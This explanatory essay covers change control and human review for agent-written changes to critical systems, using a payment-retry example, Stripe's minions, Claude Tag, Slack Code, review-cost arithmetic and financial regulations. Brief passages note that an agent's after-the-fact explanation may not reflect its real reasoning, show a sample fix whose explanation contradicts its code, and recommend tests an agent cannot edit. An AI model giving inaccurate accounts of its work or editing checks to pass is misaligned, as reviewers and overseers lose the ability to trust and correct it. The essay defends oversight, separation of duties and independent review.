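# Change control and human review for AI-generated changes to critical systems

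## How changes to critical software are controlled

Change control is the set of rules and records that govern who may change a system, what checks must come first, and how to undo a change that goes wrong. It matters most for critical systems, whose failure can harm people, stop an essential service or cause large losses. NIST, the American standards agency, describes change control as proposing, justifying, carrying out, testing and reviewing a change, and deciding what becomes of it (reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in *NIST 800-53 CM-3*). The rule, as worded in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, also requires the organisation to record each decision.

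These controls were built for the ordinary path, in which one person writes code and other people read it. Many changes now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out software tasks themselves. They read code, edit files, run tests and may run commands. Some of these changes are chat-initiated, meaning that a person (the requester) asks an agent for them in a chat message.

### One change, from idea to running system

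Suppose an online shop runs a payment service, the program that sends requests to the bank to charge customers' cards. Sometimes the bank's response does not arrive in time, the customer sees an error, and the shop loses the sale. A developer suggests that the service should resend the request.

The team settles the design before writing the code. If the bank doesn't respond to a payment request, the request may never have arrived, or the bank may have taken the money and its reply was lost. In the second case, sending the request again would charge the customer twice. So the team decides to give each purchase its own number and send that number with every attempt, and the bank will charge each number only once. Design work is meant to catch a wrong plan before the team builds it. In the code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Google describes a separate design review for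 new projects, on the view that reviewers of the finished code should not reopen those decisions. However, *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of Google's developers, found teams that disagreed about how much design to settle before code review.

The developer then writes the code and its tests on a branch, a separate copy where unfinished work cannot affect the running service. One test simulates a bank that ignores the first request and answers the second, and checks that the shop ends up with one sale. Tests mainly guard against changes that break something that used to work, and they cover only the situations somebody thought of. This test would still pass if the code mistakenly generated a new number for each attempt, because the simulated bank never took any money the first time.

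When the tests pass, the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a shared body of code that waits for checks and approval before anyone merges it. The description should explain what the change does and why. Google points out that "Bug fix" doesn't help a reviewer or someone searching the history years later. Opening the PR also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change, running the developer's tests along with everyone else's. Sadowski and colleagues report that at Google, a failed pre-commit check blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it.

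Next, an independent reviewer, someone who neither wrote the change nor asked for it, should read the code to catch mistakes that the author's tests share with the author. The fresh number for each attempt is one such mistake. It is a single readable line that looks wrong only to someone who knows why the number exists. At Google, an engineer who approves a change vouches that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. A code owner, the person or team who must approve changes to a given part of the code, also has to agree. Owners tend to have other concerns, such as whether their team has the expertise to maintain the addition. One person often gives both approvals, and an author who already owns the code may need approval from only one other engineer.

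Once the change is approved, the developer merges it into the shared code. Branch protection settings stop anyone from merging until specified checks and approvals are complete, so a hurried or dishonest colleague can't skip the earlier steps. These settings can also enforce separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it.

Some of these controls are compulsory for a payment service. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) requires a business that handles card data to document the reason for every change to its live systems and the effect on security, get approval from an authorised person, test the change, and have a procedure for returning to a secure state. If the business reviews its own software by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. The Council says that separating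 roles catches errors through oversight by another person, and makes fraud harder because two people would have to collude to hide it. A firm too small to separate the roles may use other procedures that keep its staff accountable.

After code is merged, it still has to be released to the live machines. A careful team uses a staged release, which gives the change to a small share of users or machines first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the blast radius, meaning how much of the system, and how many users, a faulty change can affect. If only one customer in a hundred gets the new retry code on the first day, it cannot double-charge the other ninety-nine that day.

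After that, the team monitors the service for faults that earlier checks missed. It watches for failed payments and complaints, and if duplicate charges appear, it rolls back the change, restoring the system's previous state. Developers at Google can create a rollback in seconds, though even a rollback needs a review. A rollback restores only the software, so somebody still has to refund the customers. A team can measure how well the whole process works over time by tracking its change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault needing repair or rollback.

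### From inspection meetings to pull requests

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an early form of code review, much more laborious than today's, that teams at IBM and elsewhere had used for about three years. Four people studied the material and then met to inspect it: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. A reader, usually the coder, talked the others through every piece of logic and every branch, at about 150 lines an hour for operating-system code. They looked for errors and left the fixing for later. Sessions ended after two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that. The moderator then followed up each error, and if the repairs touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. One inspection of operating-system code took 90 to 100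 person-hours.

In Fagan's most striking result, inspections found 82 percent of the known errors in a program of about 4,400 statements at the insurer Aetna. Unit tests found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. Only two programmers wrote that program, however, and in a systems-programming case inspections found closer to two thirds of the errors. Fagan cautioned that IBM's figures would not represent every situation. He also noted that inspections give way to immediate work pressure unless managers schedule time for them.

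The expense of Fagan's rigid inspection process led people to look for lighter methods. By the early 1990s, researchers were trying alternatives, including inspections in smaller phases, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). One study from that period, which Bacchelli and Bird cite in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), found that scheduling alone wasted 20 percent of the time a traditional inspection took. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), the most important finding was that reviewers could find a substantial number of defects without meeting in person. Members of open-source projects, who seldom worked in the same building, reviewed each other's changes by email. Later came tools, including the pull request, that show the old and new code together and let reviewers attach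 comments to single lines.

Sadowski and colleagues' analysis of nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016 shows how light code review has become. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. Half of all reviews finished in under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in an earlier study of projects at AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

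The new format also changed when people find errors. In Fagan's meetings, participants found them while the coder explained the program aloud. A modern reviewer usually starts alone, with a written description and the changed lines, and has to ask for more information if the description is inadequate.

### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small errors of logic. Comments on making code tidier or more readable made up 29 percent, and the next largest group was questions and answers about what the change did and why. The figures show that reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than defects. They do not show that review fails at its main job, because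 counting comments understates the value of a rare one that prevents a serious error, such as charging a customer twice.

Much of the value of code review beyond finding bugs is that it helps developers understand the code. Sadowski interviewed the early Google employee who had introduced review there, who said it was meant to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Review would also ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge stayed in the company when somebody left. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 Google developers about a recent change, only two said the review comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that review at the company was valuable.

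Accountability is another purpose, and perhaps a more important one for a critical system. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to make changes secretly. If the payment service starts charging people twice, the PR shows who wrote the retry code, who approved it, and what they said to each other about it. Google treats its old reviews as a historical record, so any engineer can look up when a pattern entered the code and read the discussion around it.

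### What these controls take for granted

This process depends on the author understanding the change. Google expects authors to be ready to explain their choices, and Fagan's inspections could hardly have worked if the coder couldn't talk through the code. When an agent writes the retry code, the developer who submits it may never have worked out why each purchase needs a single number, and perhaps nobody has. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory of code review in the era of agents. One of its main elements is lost intent, which means that code arrives without the reasoning behind it because no human author formed any. The theory reflects practitioners' opinions, and the researchers present it as still to be tested.

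Before AI agents, no rule was needed to keep authors from producing changes faster than reviewers could read them, because code was slow to write. The median developer in the Google data wrote about three changes a week, and the median reviewer read four. Agents can produce changes much faster. Agarwal and colleagues cite a count of more than 400,000 pull requests that a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, opened on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release. Google has long generated many changes automatically, but people have already reviewed the process that produces them, so each team need only check the effect on its own code. An agent writes a new change for each new task, so no earlier review of this kind covers it.

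Review also relies on the author being available to answer questions. Reviewers at Microsoft said their hardest problem was understanding the reason for a change, and Bacchelli and Bird found that they went to talk to the author in person in 20 to 40 percent of cases. An agent will answer the same question fluently, but the explanation it gives when asked may not be the actual reason it wrote the code that way, and the developer who gave it the task may not know the reason either.

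Agents also make it less clear who counts as an independent reviewer. In work that Agarwal and colleagues summarise, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written PRs, while 21.5 percent of human-written PRs had no independent reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. Under the definition used for the payment example, the developer is an author because they asked for the change.

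People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human approval of agent-written code gives only an appearance of assurance, but would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code. Agarwal and colleagues hold that the effect of agents depends on a team's expertise and how it organises its reviews.

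Change-control records don't show how carefully a reviewer examined a change. An assessor following the PCI Security Standards Council's procedures picks recent changes and traces each one to its change-control documents. For the retry code, the assessor would find a named approval, and the entry would look the same whether the reviewer had spent an hour asking where the purchase number comes from or approved the change in ten seconds. When does an approval reduce the risk of a change rather than only record that someone clicked a button?

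## How a chat message becomes a change to a running system

A change requested in chat can reach its reviewer without any earlier discussion of its design. Someone describes a problem in a chat channel, an agent writes the code, and the person who has to approve it may be the first to think hard about the design. If the change adds retry code to a payment service, for example, the reviewer may have to work out why a second request might charge a customer twice, a problem that a team could have discussed before anyone wrote the code.

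### From a Slack message to a pull request at Stripe

The payments company Stripe calls its in-house coding agents minions. According to Stripe's *Minions*, engineers most often start one from Slack, the workplace chat app, by tagging it in the thread where colleagues are discussing a change. *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski started a minion by reacting to a message with an emoji. His choice of emoji also determined which code repository the agent would work in. The agent's instructions were a fixed opening, "Implement this task completely," followed by the text of the message.

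The minion can read the whole thread and any links in it. Before the agent starts, ordinary software follows the links that look useful and fetches material such as internal documentation or ticket details. As the agent moves through the code, it also reads rules that engineers have written for particular directories.

The agent works on a devbox, a cloud machine of the kind Stripe's engineers already use, which is ready within ten seconds. A devbox cannot reach real customer data, live services or the open internet, so Stripe lets the agent work there without asking permission at each step. According to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, the agent decides how to write the code and fix failures, but fixed programs handle routine steps so that the agent can't skip them. One such step is running linters, which check code for style and common mistakes.

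Local checks run first and take less than five seconds. CI then selects the relevant tests from more than three million. If any fail without an automatic fix available, the minion gets one chance to fix them. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the person who requested it, because Stripe thinks further rounds aren't worth running.

That person looks at the result and can send it back with more instructions or finish it by hand. Minions do not merge their own work. If the result looks good, the person opens the PR and asks another Stripe engineer to review it.

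Stripe reported over 1,000 merged PRs a week from minions in February 2026, and over 1,300 about ten days later. Vo repeated the second figure in March, and Port's *Inside the Software Factory*, a software vendor's profile of Stripe's system, still lists it. Stripe's posts do not give the company's total number of merged PRs, so the minions' share is unknown. Port also lists the measures Stripe has published, and none covers review time or change failure rate. Engineers at Stripe clearly approve these changes in large numbers, on code that handles over $1 trillion in payments a year, but there is no public data on how often they are right to approve them.

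### Claude Tag and Slack Code

Stripe built minions for its own staff. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a product that works similarly, described in *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Claude joins a Slack channel as a member, and anyone there can give it a task. By default that includes everyone in the company's Slack workspace, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, though an administrator can restrict access. Claude works in a temporary, isolated environment and returns a draft PR with a link to the thread. Users can also ask Claude to monitor a bug channel continuously. Anthropic says Claude will then open a draft fix for any report it can reproduce, without a separate request for each one.

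Anthropic says that much of its own code now arrives this way, but it has worded the figure differently each time. It said in the launch announcement that Claude Tag created 65 percent of the product team's code. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, quotes Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of Claude product, as saying that it "lands 65% of our product eng PRs", which she confirmed meant the product engineering team alone. In a notice for an online event, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude opens roughly 65 percent of "our pull requests", without naming a team. The three figures measure different things, namely code written, PRs merged and PRs opened. Wu's is the most specific, since it refers to one team's merged PRs. She also said that Claude Code, Anthropic's older coding tool, is still the best place for the most complex tasks, so Claude Tag's PRs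 may be smaller than average and its share of the code lower than its share of PRs.

Slack and its owner, Salesforce, launched Slack Code in August 2026. When someone mentions an agent for a larger task, Slack opens a code channel, a temporary space where colleagues can see the changed lines, try a preview, and redirect or stop the agent. Slack Code works with agents from several companies, including Anthropic and GitHub. The launch post, *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), reports that over 70 percent of code channels open and close within a day, "from idea to merged PR".

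People who are not engineers can make requests in all of these systems. Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* describes a product manager who sees a bug report and asks an agent for a fix. The manager then brings in an engineer, who checks the changed lines, runs the preview and tells the agent to open a PR and merge it to production. Salesforce says this process involves "no ticket, no meeting, no waiting". For high-stakes changes, Steigman and Bowman offer "a fast approval, right in the channel".

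In that example, the engineer gives the go-ahead before the PR exists, and opening the PR is what normally starts CI. Unless the agent had already run the full tests, the engineer would be deciding without the results.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Suppose the retry had begun as a Slack message: "Payments fail when the bank is slow, can we resend them?" The sender doesn't mention double charges, perhaps because they don't know that a payment can go through even when the reply is lost. They also don't specify how many times to try, how long to wait, or what the customer should see in the meantime. Stripe designed minions to run without interaction between the message and the finished branch, so the minion can't ask about these points and has to decide them itself. The reviewer then sees finished code that doesn't show that these choices were made.

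Human developers also leave much unwritten, but one who decided to reuse the purchase number can usually remember why when a reviewer asks.

*The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide for companies that are reorganising around coding agents, advises teams to store three documents with the code. The first records what the originator wants and why, the second sets out the design, and the third is a plan that names the files to change and the tests that will prove the change works. A person accepts each document before the next stage begins. Small, well-bounded requests made through Claude Tag can skip these steps and go straight to a PR. The retry might easily be treated as small because it is only a few lines of code, but the danger comes from a fact about banks that the code doesn't mention.

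An explanation that an agent writes afterwards is a poor substitute. Salesforce's launch page shows a sample fix for a "Buy now" button that customers can't read, and it looks convincing at a glance, but the explanation doesn't match the code. In the explanation, the fault is the label's colour, and the background is pink in one paragraph and yellow in the next. The code leaves the label alone and changes the background from one purple to another. The example is marketing artwork, so it isn't evidence of how well agents explain themselves.

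### Who the author is, and whose permissions apply

The name on the PR depends on how the company has connected its agent. At Stripe, the engineer who started the minion opens the PR. ZenML's *Building a Custom Background Coding Agent with Cloud-Based Sandboxes* describes a similar setup at the financial technology company Ramp, where the agent opens each PR with an individual user's GitHub credentials, so GitHub attributes it to that person. Claude Tag's PRs, by contrast, are "authored by Claude rather than by a person", according to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, even when someone makes the request in a private message.

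The choice of PR author affects who can approve the change. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that authors cannot approve their own PRs. At Ramp, this rule prevents the requester from approving the change. When Claude's account is the author, the rule does not prevent the requester from approving it. GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the requester's approval of a Copilot PR does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve. GitHub describes that exception only for Copilot, so a company that uses a different agent should check whether its settings have the same effect.

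Permissions are also more complicated than for a human developer. A personal assistant can borrow the access of the person using it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that this does not work in a shared channel, where several people may be directing the agent at once and it may still be working long after the person who asked has logged off. Claude therefore has its own accounts, and administrators decide what those accounts can reach from each channel. Anthropic states that what Claude can do in a channel never changes based on who asked, so a member without access to a repository can have Claude read it if the channel has access. Anthropic concedes that this is unusual and plans to add an optional check on the requester's own permissions.

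Joining a channel effectively gives a person access to code. Someone who adds a contractor to an engineering channel for one conversation may also let the contractor have Claude change the payment service. Anthropic lets administrators limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have, or restrict who may use Claude at all. Some limits apply no matter who asks. For instance, Claude can't approve a deployment that is waiting for a person's approval.

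### What the chat record proves

Anthropic's playbook describes the channel as "the audit trail", and Steigman and Bowman write that an archived code channel remains "like an audit log". The thread is good evidence for an auditor following a single change, because the PR links back to it and it shows what somebody asked for, what the agent reported and who replied. Many ordinary PRs preserve less about where the idea for a change came from.

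Establishing who asked for what is harder across a whole company. At launch, Anthropic told administrators that they could view a log of everything Claude had done, "along with who requested each task", but its current documentation says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". An auditor has to start from the PR, or from the logs of whatever system Claude used, and work back to a thread. Anthropic's export of network activity can miss requests, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no request was made. Only Enterprise customers can get full transcripts, which include the agent's tool calls and their results. GitHub links Copilot's actions to users more directly. According to Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of?*, GitHub's audit events have separate fields for the user, the agent's session, and whether the actor was an agent.

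Even a complete transcript would be missing some information. A thumbs-up in the thread doesn't show whether its sender opened the changed files, or whether they meant to approve the idea, the preview or the release. With a standing watch, there may be no request for the change. The auditor would find a bug report from someone who never asked for code, and an instruction that a colleague left in the channel months earlier.

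### Whether this is ordinary development

According to Vo, Kaliski says that code must meet the same standard whether an engineer or an engineer's agent wrote it. Stripe applies strong tests, human review and a way to roll back a release in both cases. If these controls can catch a bad change from a new employee, they should be able to catch one from an agent.

Steigman and Bowman also argue that a developer who works with an agent in a private tab shows colleagues only the end result, whereas in a channel somebody can catch a wrong assumption early. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic told Willison that working in view of colleagues also reduces careless use of the agent. This seems plausible. Someone from the payments team might reply within a minute that resending could charge people twice. But that person has to be reading the channel, and nobody is responsible for watching it the way a reviewer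 is responsible for a PR.

The main argument against treating a chat-initiated change like any other is that the usual checks rely on a clear request and an author who understands the code, and such a change may have neither. Tests can't catch the violation of a requirement that nobody stated, and each person who passes a request along can lose a detail that the reviewer would need. GoTranscript's *Claude Tag launches in Slack for faster team shipping (Full Transcript)* reproduces an Anthropic promotional video in which a request is passed along this way. A sales representative mentions a feature that big customers are waiting for, and a colleague tells the feature's owner, who tags Claude. Claude then opens the PR and lands the change.

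The published numbers give only weak grounds for objecting to the speed of these approvals. Merging within a day is not alarming in itself, since ordinary reviews at Google often take only hours, and some code channels presumably handle small jobs like changing a button's colour. Offering fast approval for high-stakes changes is more worrying, because those are the changes for which reviewers most need the freedom to take their time.

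AI-generated changes can be treated like any other change only if they go through the same review, and the platform's settings have to enforce that. Anthropic advises users who don't want Claude to approve or merge pull requests to turn on branch protection, because wording in the task is "an instruction Claude can lose track of, not a control". Approval in chat also shouldn't replace approval on the pull request, where the reviewer has the whole change and the test results together.

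The request also has to include enough information. Before an agent starts work on anything that moves money, someone who knows the system should write down what must stay true (here, that the bank charges each purchase once), preferably as a test that the agent can't edit. Anthropic's playbook recommends blocking edits to test files during bug fixes. Good records also help. Linear, which sells project-tracking software, describes how Ramp's agent can trace a bug from a customer's request through the specification to the code because Ramp has kept its specifications and customer feedback in one place since 2019. Finally, a person who can explain the code has to take responsibility for it before it merges.

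Stripe says it meets several of these conditions, including the second engineer. Wu told Willison that Anthropic's code owners still review critical changes to the core of its products by hand, while some of the outer layers now get only automated review.

### Why the requester is not an independent reviewer

For many agent-written pull requests, the requester is the only person who looks at the change. If the person who typed the message about slow banks is a capable engineer, they may seem like a suitable reviewer, because they can read the code fresh, having not written it, and they know better than anyone what they wanted.

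Requesters should check the code themselves, as Stripe's engineers do before they open a minion's PR, but they check it against their own idea of the problem. If that idea leaves out the possibility that the bank's reply was lost, they will see that the code resends the request and be satisfied. The agent worked from the same incomplete idea and probably wrote its tests from it too. The team needs an independent reviewer because someone with a different understanding of the system might ask what happens if the first payment went through. Requesters who aren't engineers are even less able to check the change, because they can judge the preview but not the code.

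Separation of duties also guards against fraud, which a requester's skill does not prevent. Anthropic's playbook claims that its process preserves this separation because the agent that wrote the code "has no way to approve it". But this restriction does not stop a requester from having the agent write whatever they like and then approving it themselves, with a software account listed as the author.

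GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that teams can choose to count Copilot's approval towards the number a repository requires. If only one is required, Copilot's approval can meet the requirement, and the requester could be the only human involved in the change.

Shared channels make it harder to decide who the requester is. The engineer in Salesforce's example is independent at first, but if they spend twenty minutes telling the agent how to restructure the fix, the design is partly theirs and somebody else should approve it. For a standing watch, the person who set it up should count as the requester. The line between requester and reviewer is a bit unclear, since reviewers have always asked for corrections and then approved the result. A reasonable test is whether the person told the agent what to build or only pointed out faults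 in what it had built.

All of this takes a second person's time on every request, just when requests have become very easy to make. That time is well spent on a payment service but may not be on the colour of a button, and if a company requires review for every change, its reviewers may start approving without reading.

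## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

A company whose reviewers can't read every change carefully has to choose which ones they will read. It can sort changes by risk, which means judging how much harm each one could do before anyone reviews it, and setting the checks to match. The idea is older than coding agents. Under NIST's change control rule, an organisation first decides and documents which types of change the process covers. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for American government agencies, gives the rule's current text in *Configuration Management (CM)*.

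### What makes a change risky

The most obvious criterion is blast radius, meaning how many customers a fault would reach. Reversibility is harder to judge, because undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. Rolling back the retry code, for example, doesn't refund anyone who paid twice. Changes to access rights are dangerous because nothing seems to break when they go wrong. If a change lets every employee read card numbers, no customer sees an error, and the fault can go unnoticed until someone abuses it. Money and personal data matter because a fault can harm people outside the company and may break the law. The last criterion is whether a fault could injure someone, since refunds and backups can't undo an injury.

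Here is how the criteria apply to four changes that an agent might make to the online shop after a single chat message:

| Change | Blast radius | Can the team undo the harm? | What else is at stake | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the "Buy now" button | Every shopper, slightly | Yes, within minutes | Usually nothing | Automated checks |
| Resend a payment request when the bank is slow | Customers whose bank is slow | Only by refunding them | Money | Someone who knows the payment system reads every line |
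| Delete accounts unused for three years | Every account that matches the condition | Only from a backup | Personal data | Someone checks the condition and a sample of the matching accounts before it runs |
| Change which machines can reach the payment service | Everything that depends on the connection | Usually, unless it locks out the engineers too | Access rights, and people's safety on a hospital's network | Someone who knows the network reads it and confirms a way back in |

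Any of these could be a single line of code, so length is a poor guide to risk. In the deletion, one reversed comparison would remove the active accounts and keep the abandoned ones. The type of change is also an imperfect guide, because a text label is usually harmless but can do harm if it shows a price or the dose a nurse's pump will deliver.

A change should need a person's approval if it poses a serious risk in any one area. If the scores for each area are added together instead, a seriously harmful deletion could go through without approval because it scores low on money, access and safety.

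An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly sorts changes by three questions. Does the change directly control access, money or the integrity of data? Would a bug in it stop the live service for more than 15 minutes? Can the team roll it back without manual work? The essay treats a yes to any of them as a sign of high risk, but for the third question the high-risk answer should be no. It presents 15 minutes as a starting point, and the limit might be one minute for a trading system or 16 hours for a system that processes data in batches.

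When a change starts in a chat, neither the requester nor the agent is well placed to apply these criteria. The requester wants the change to go through, and the agent knows little beyond the thread, the code and whatever documents it can reach. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, asks authors to state a risk tier in every PR. That helps the reviewer, but the author's label shouldn't be used to decide whether the change needs review.

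O'Reilly's essay suggests a bot that labels each PR according to the files it changes and blocks high-risk merges until someone other than the builder has reviewed them. The bot could use a written list of critical systems, such as the one Amazon keeps. Persuasion and deadlines don't affect the bot's labels, but it misses risky changes in ordinary files. For example, if the deletion job uses a shared function to calculate account age, a change to that function could make the job delete the wrong accounts without touching any file on the list. It is safer to use both labels and apply the higher one.

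There is some evidence that people can identify riskier changes. *Implementing technology change*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Changes that firms had classed as major, the top category, caused incidents 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes. But major changes accounted for only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. The rest, roughly four in five, came from other changes, although many of those incidents may have been minor.

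### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the fault > cost of the review.

As an illustration, suppose a change has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious fault, a reviewer would catch 40 percent of such faults, and an uncaught fault would cost $500,000. The review is then worth 0.02 × 0.40 × $500,000, or $4,000 on average. If an uncaught fault would cost only $5,000, the review is worth $40 on average.

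A human reviewer adds an estimated 15 to 30 minutes per PR, according to O'Reilly's essay, which bases the figure on practitioners' accounts of their own work. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, each review costs $25 to $50. The first review is worth at least 80 times its cost, and the second roughly breaks even. On these assumptions, a half-hour review is worthwhile whenever the fault would cost more than $6,250.

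All three inputs are hard to know. The formula needs the fault rate before review, but the FCA's 1.6 percent counts faults that got past the firms' checks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2 percent in the example. If reviewers had caught 40 percent of the faults, the rate before review would have been about 2.7 percent. The FCA also found large differences between firms, and its data comes from 2019, before coding agents.

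The reviewer's chance of catching a fault varies even more, because it depends on how well the reviewer knows the system. An estimate of that chance should count only faults that the tests would have missed. A company can count the faults its reviewers catch, but it usually learns about the ones they miss only when something breaks.

The cost of a fault depends on the controls that come after review. If a staged release limits the retry to one customer in a hundred, and the team notices the double charges in time, a $500,000 fault might become a $5,000 one. The same review would then be worth $40 instead of $4,000. The cost of a faulty account deletion that runs all at once would not fall in this way.

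Averages also hide rare disasters. In the FCA's sample, only 14 percent of the incidents caused by changes affected customers, yet changes caused 24 percent of the incidents that firms rated high severity. Most faults are presumably cheap and a few are very expensive, so a company's estimate depends on events it has seldom or never experienced. Few companies would want to defend any dollar figure for faults that could hurt people.

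The formula also omits the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer and the benefit of spreading knowledge of the code. It is still useful for changes far from the break-even point. If both percentages in the example were half as large, reviewing the $500,000 change would still be worth $1,000. For changes near the break-even point, the inputs are too uncertain to determine whether review is worthwhile.

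### Three policies for human review

The simplest policy is for a person to review every change, which avoids the risk of misjudging which ones need review. Stripe does this for its minions' pull requests, and Osmani reports that teams that use AI reviewers for a first pass still require a person to sign off.

The objection to this policy is that there is too much code to review. If each review takes 15 to 30 minutes, the figure O'Reilly gives, Stripe's 1,300 agent-written PRs a week would take 325 to 650 hours, or about 8 to 16 people reviewing full time. A large company can employ that many reviewers, but ten times as many PRs would require 80 to 160.

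Reviewers' attention may be a tighter limit than the budget. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that code review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code at a time, and it advises businesses to monitor reviewers' workload. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, studies how organisations deliver software. Its *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because people then can't concentrate on the changes that need attention.

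Under the second policy, people review only regulated and critical code, and AI reviewers handle the rest. In the summary table of its August 2026 playbook, Anthropic recommends that human review be "reserved for regulated and critical code". But in the detailed steps, it advises companies to use branch protection so that a code owner must approve each PR, whatever the AI reviewer found, and to have a release manager authorise every release to the live system. A company that followed these steps would be close to the first policy. Anthropic's own practice, as Cat Wu described it to Willison, is closer to the second policy, since some outer layers of its products get only automated review.

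This policy saves the most human time, but it depends heavily on sorting the changes correctly. Suppose one in a hundred changes labelled routine is really the $500,000 kind. With the earlier figures, reviewing a routine change is then worth about $80, with about $40 coming from the mislabelled changes and about $40 from the rest. That is more than the review costs, so reviewing everything would be worthwhile if reviewers read routine changes as carefully as critical ones, which they probably won't. It would be cheaper to have people review a random sample of the routine changes, see how often the labels are wrong, and correct the sorting rules.

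Under the third policy, people inspect the design of a change without reading each line. O'Reilly's essay recommends this for lower-risk work, such as non-critical utilities and changes that strong tests already protect. It reserves line-by-line reading for changes that affect authentication, permissions or the movement of money, or that destroy data. It also says the agent that wrote a high-risk change should never be its only reviewer, but that one agent may both build and check lower-risk work if the tests are stronger.

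Reviewing the design would catch a retry that had no purchase number, but it would miss code that generated a new number for each attempt, because that mistake is in a line of code and not in the design. This kind of review also needs a written design, which a change requested in a chat may not have.

For the online shop, an independent reviewer should read the retry, the deletion and the network setting in full, while the button can go through on automated checks. Design inspection suits the large middle group of changes, such as a new report for the sales team. If the team can't tell which group a change belongs to, that's a good reason to have a person review it.

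### What existing rules require

Regulated companies can't decide this by arithmetic alone, because some rules specify who has to approve a change.

The European Union's rules for financial firms are the clearest on whether someone who requests a change can also approve it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings. It requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and carry them out. A requester therefore can't be the approver, even if an agent wrote all the code. Firms must also have fall-back procedures for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one, and must name who is responsible for them. In an emergency, a firm can make a change before approving it, with safeguards, but must reassess and approve it afterwards.

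The independence rule applies to changes of any size. A bank can sort changes by risk to decide how closely to examine each one, but it can't exempt any of them from independent approval. The article on change management doesn't say that the approver must be human. A bank might argue that an AI reviewer controlled by a separate risk department counts as an independent function. That argument would be much weaker if the developers configured the reviewer themselves, since they could relax its checks whenever it blocked their changes.

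For businesses that handle card data, the approval a change needs depends on how they review code. The PCI Security Standards Council allows manual review, automated review or a combination. After a manual review, a manager must also approve the change. Under the standard, this can be anyone who is formally accountable for releases and neither wrote nor reviewed the code. These conditions apply only to manual review, so a business could apparently avoid them by using only an AI reviewer. It would still need documented approval from an authorised party, which presumably means a person.

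The card rules are less clear about whether the person who requested a change may review it. The standard bars the "originating code author" from reviewing the code manually, but a requester can point out that the agent wrote it. Read literally, the rule might let an engineer request a payment change and then review it, leaving only a manager's approval. A product manager could not do the same, because the standard also requires reviewers to know secure coding. Advice from the PCI Security Standards Council doesn't settle the question. At the end of August 2026, no title in its *All FAQs* mentioned AI-written code or AI reviewers. The closest official statement, in its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), is that AI is a tool and cannot take the role of an assessor. That guidance is about compliance audits, but a business that lets AI approve its payment code should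 expect an assessor to ask who made the judgment.

NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security rules that American agencies use, gives organisations more freedom. Its basic change control rule requires them to consider security and privacy effects before approving a change. A stricter additional rule blocks changes until the designated approvals arrive, but FedRAMP requires it only in Class D, its most demanding category. The organisation chooses the approvers, so both rules, as worded, allow it to choose the requester or an AI reviewer.

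A separate NIST rule, dual authorization, is harder for an AI reviewer or a product manager to satisfy. Under older NIST guidance, republished on the site STIG Viewer, two qualified individuals must carry out the change together, each with enough expertise to tell whether it correctly implements what was approved. An AI reviewer isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, and most product managers wouldn't have the expertise. An engineer who requested the change could be one of the two. However, none of FedRAMP's categories includes dual authorization, so a cloud provider can meet the programme's requirements without it.

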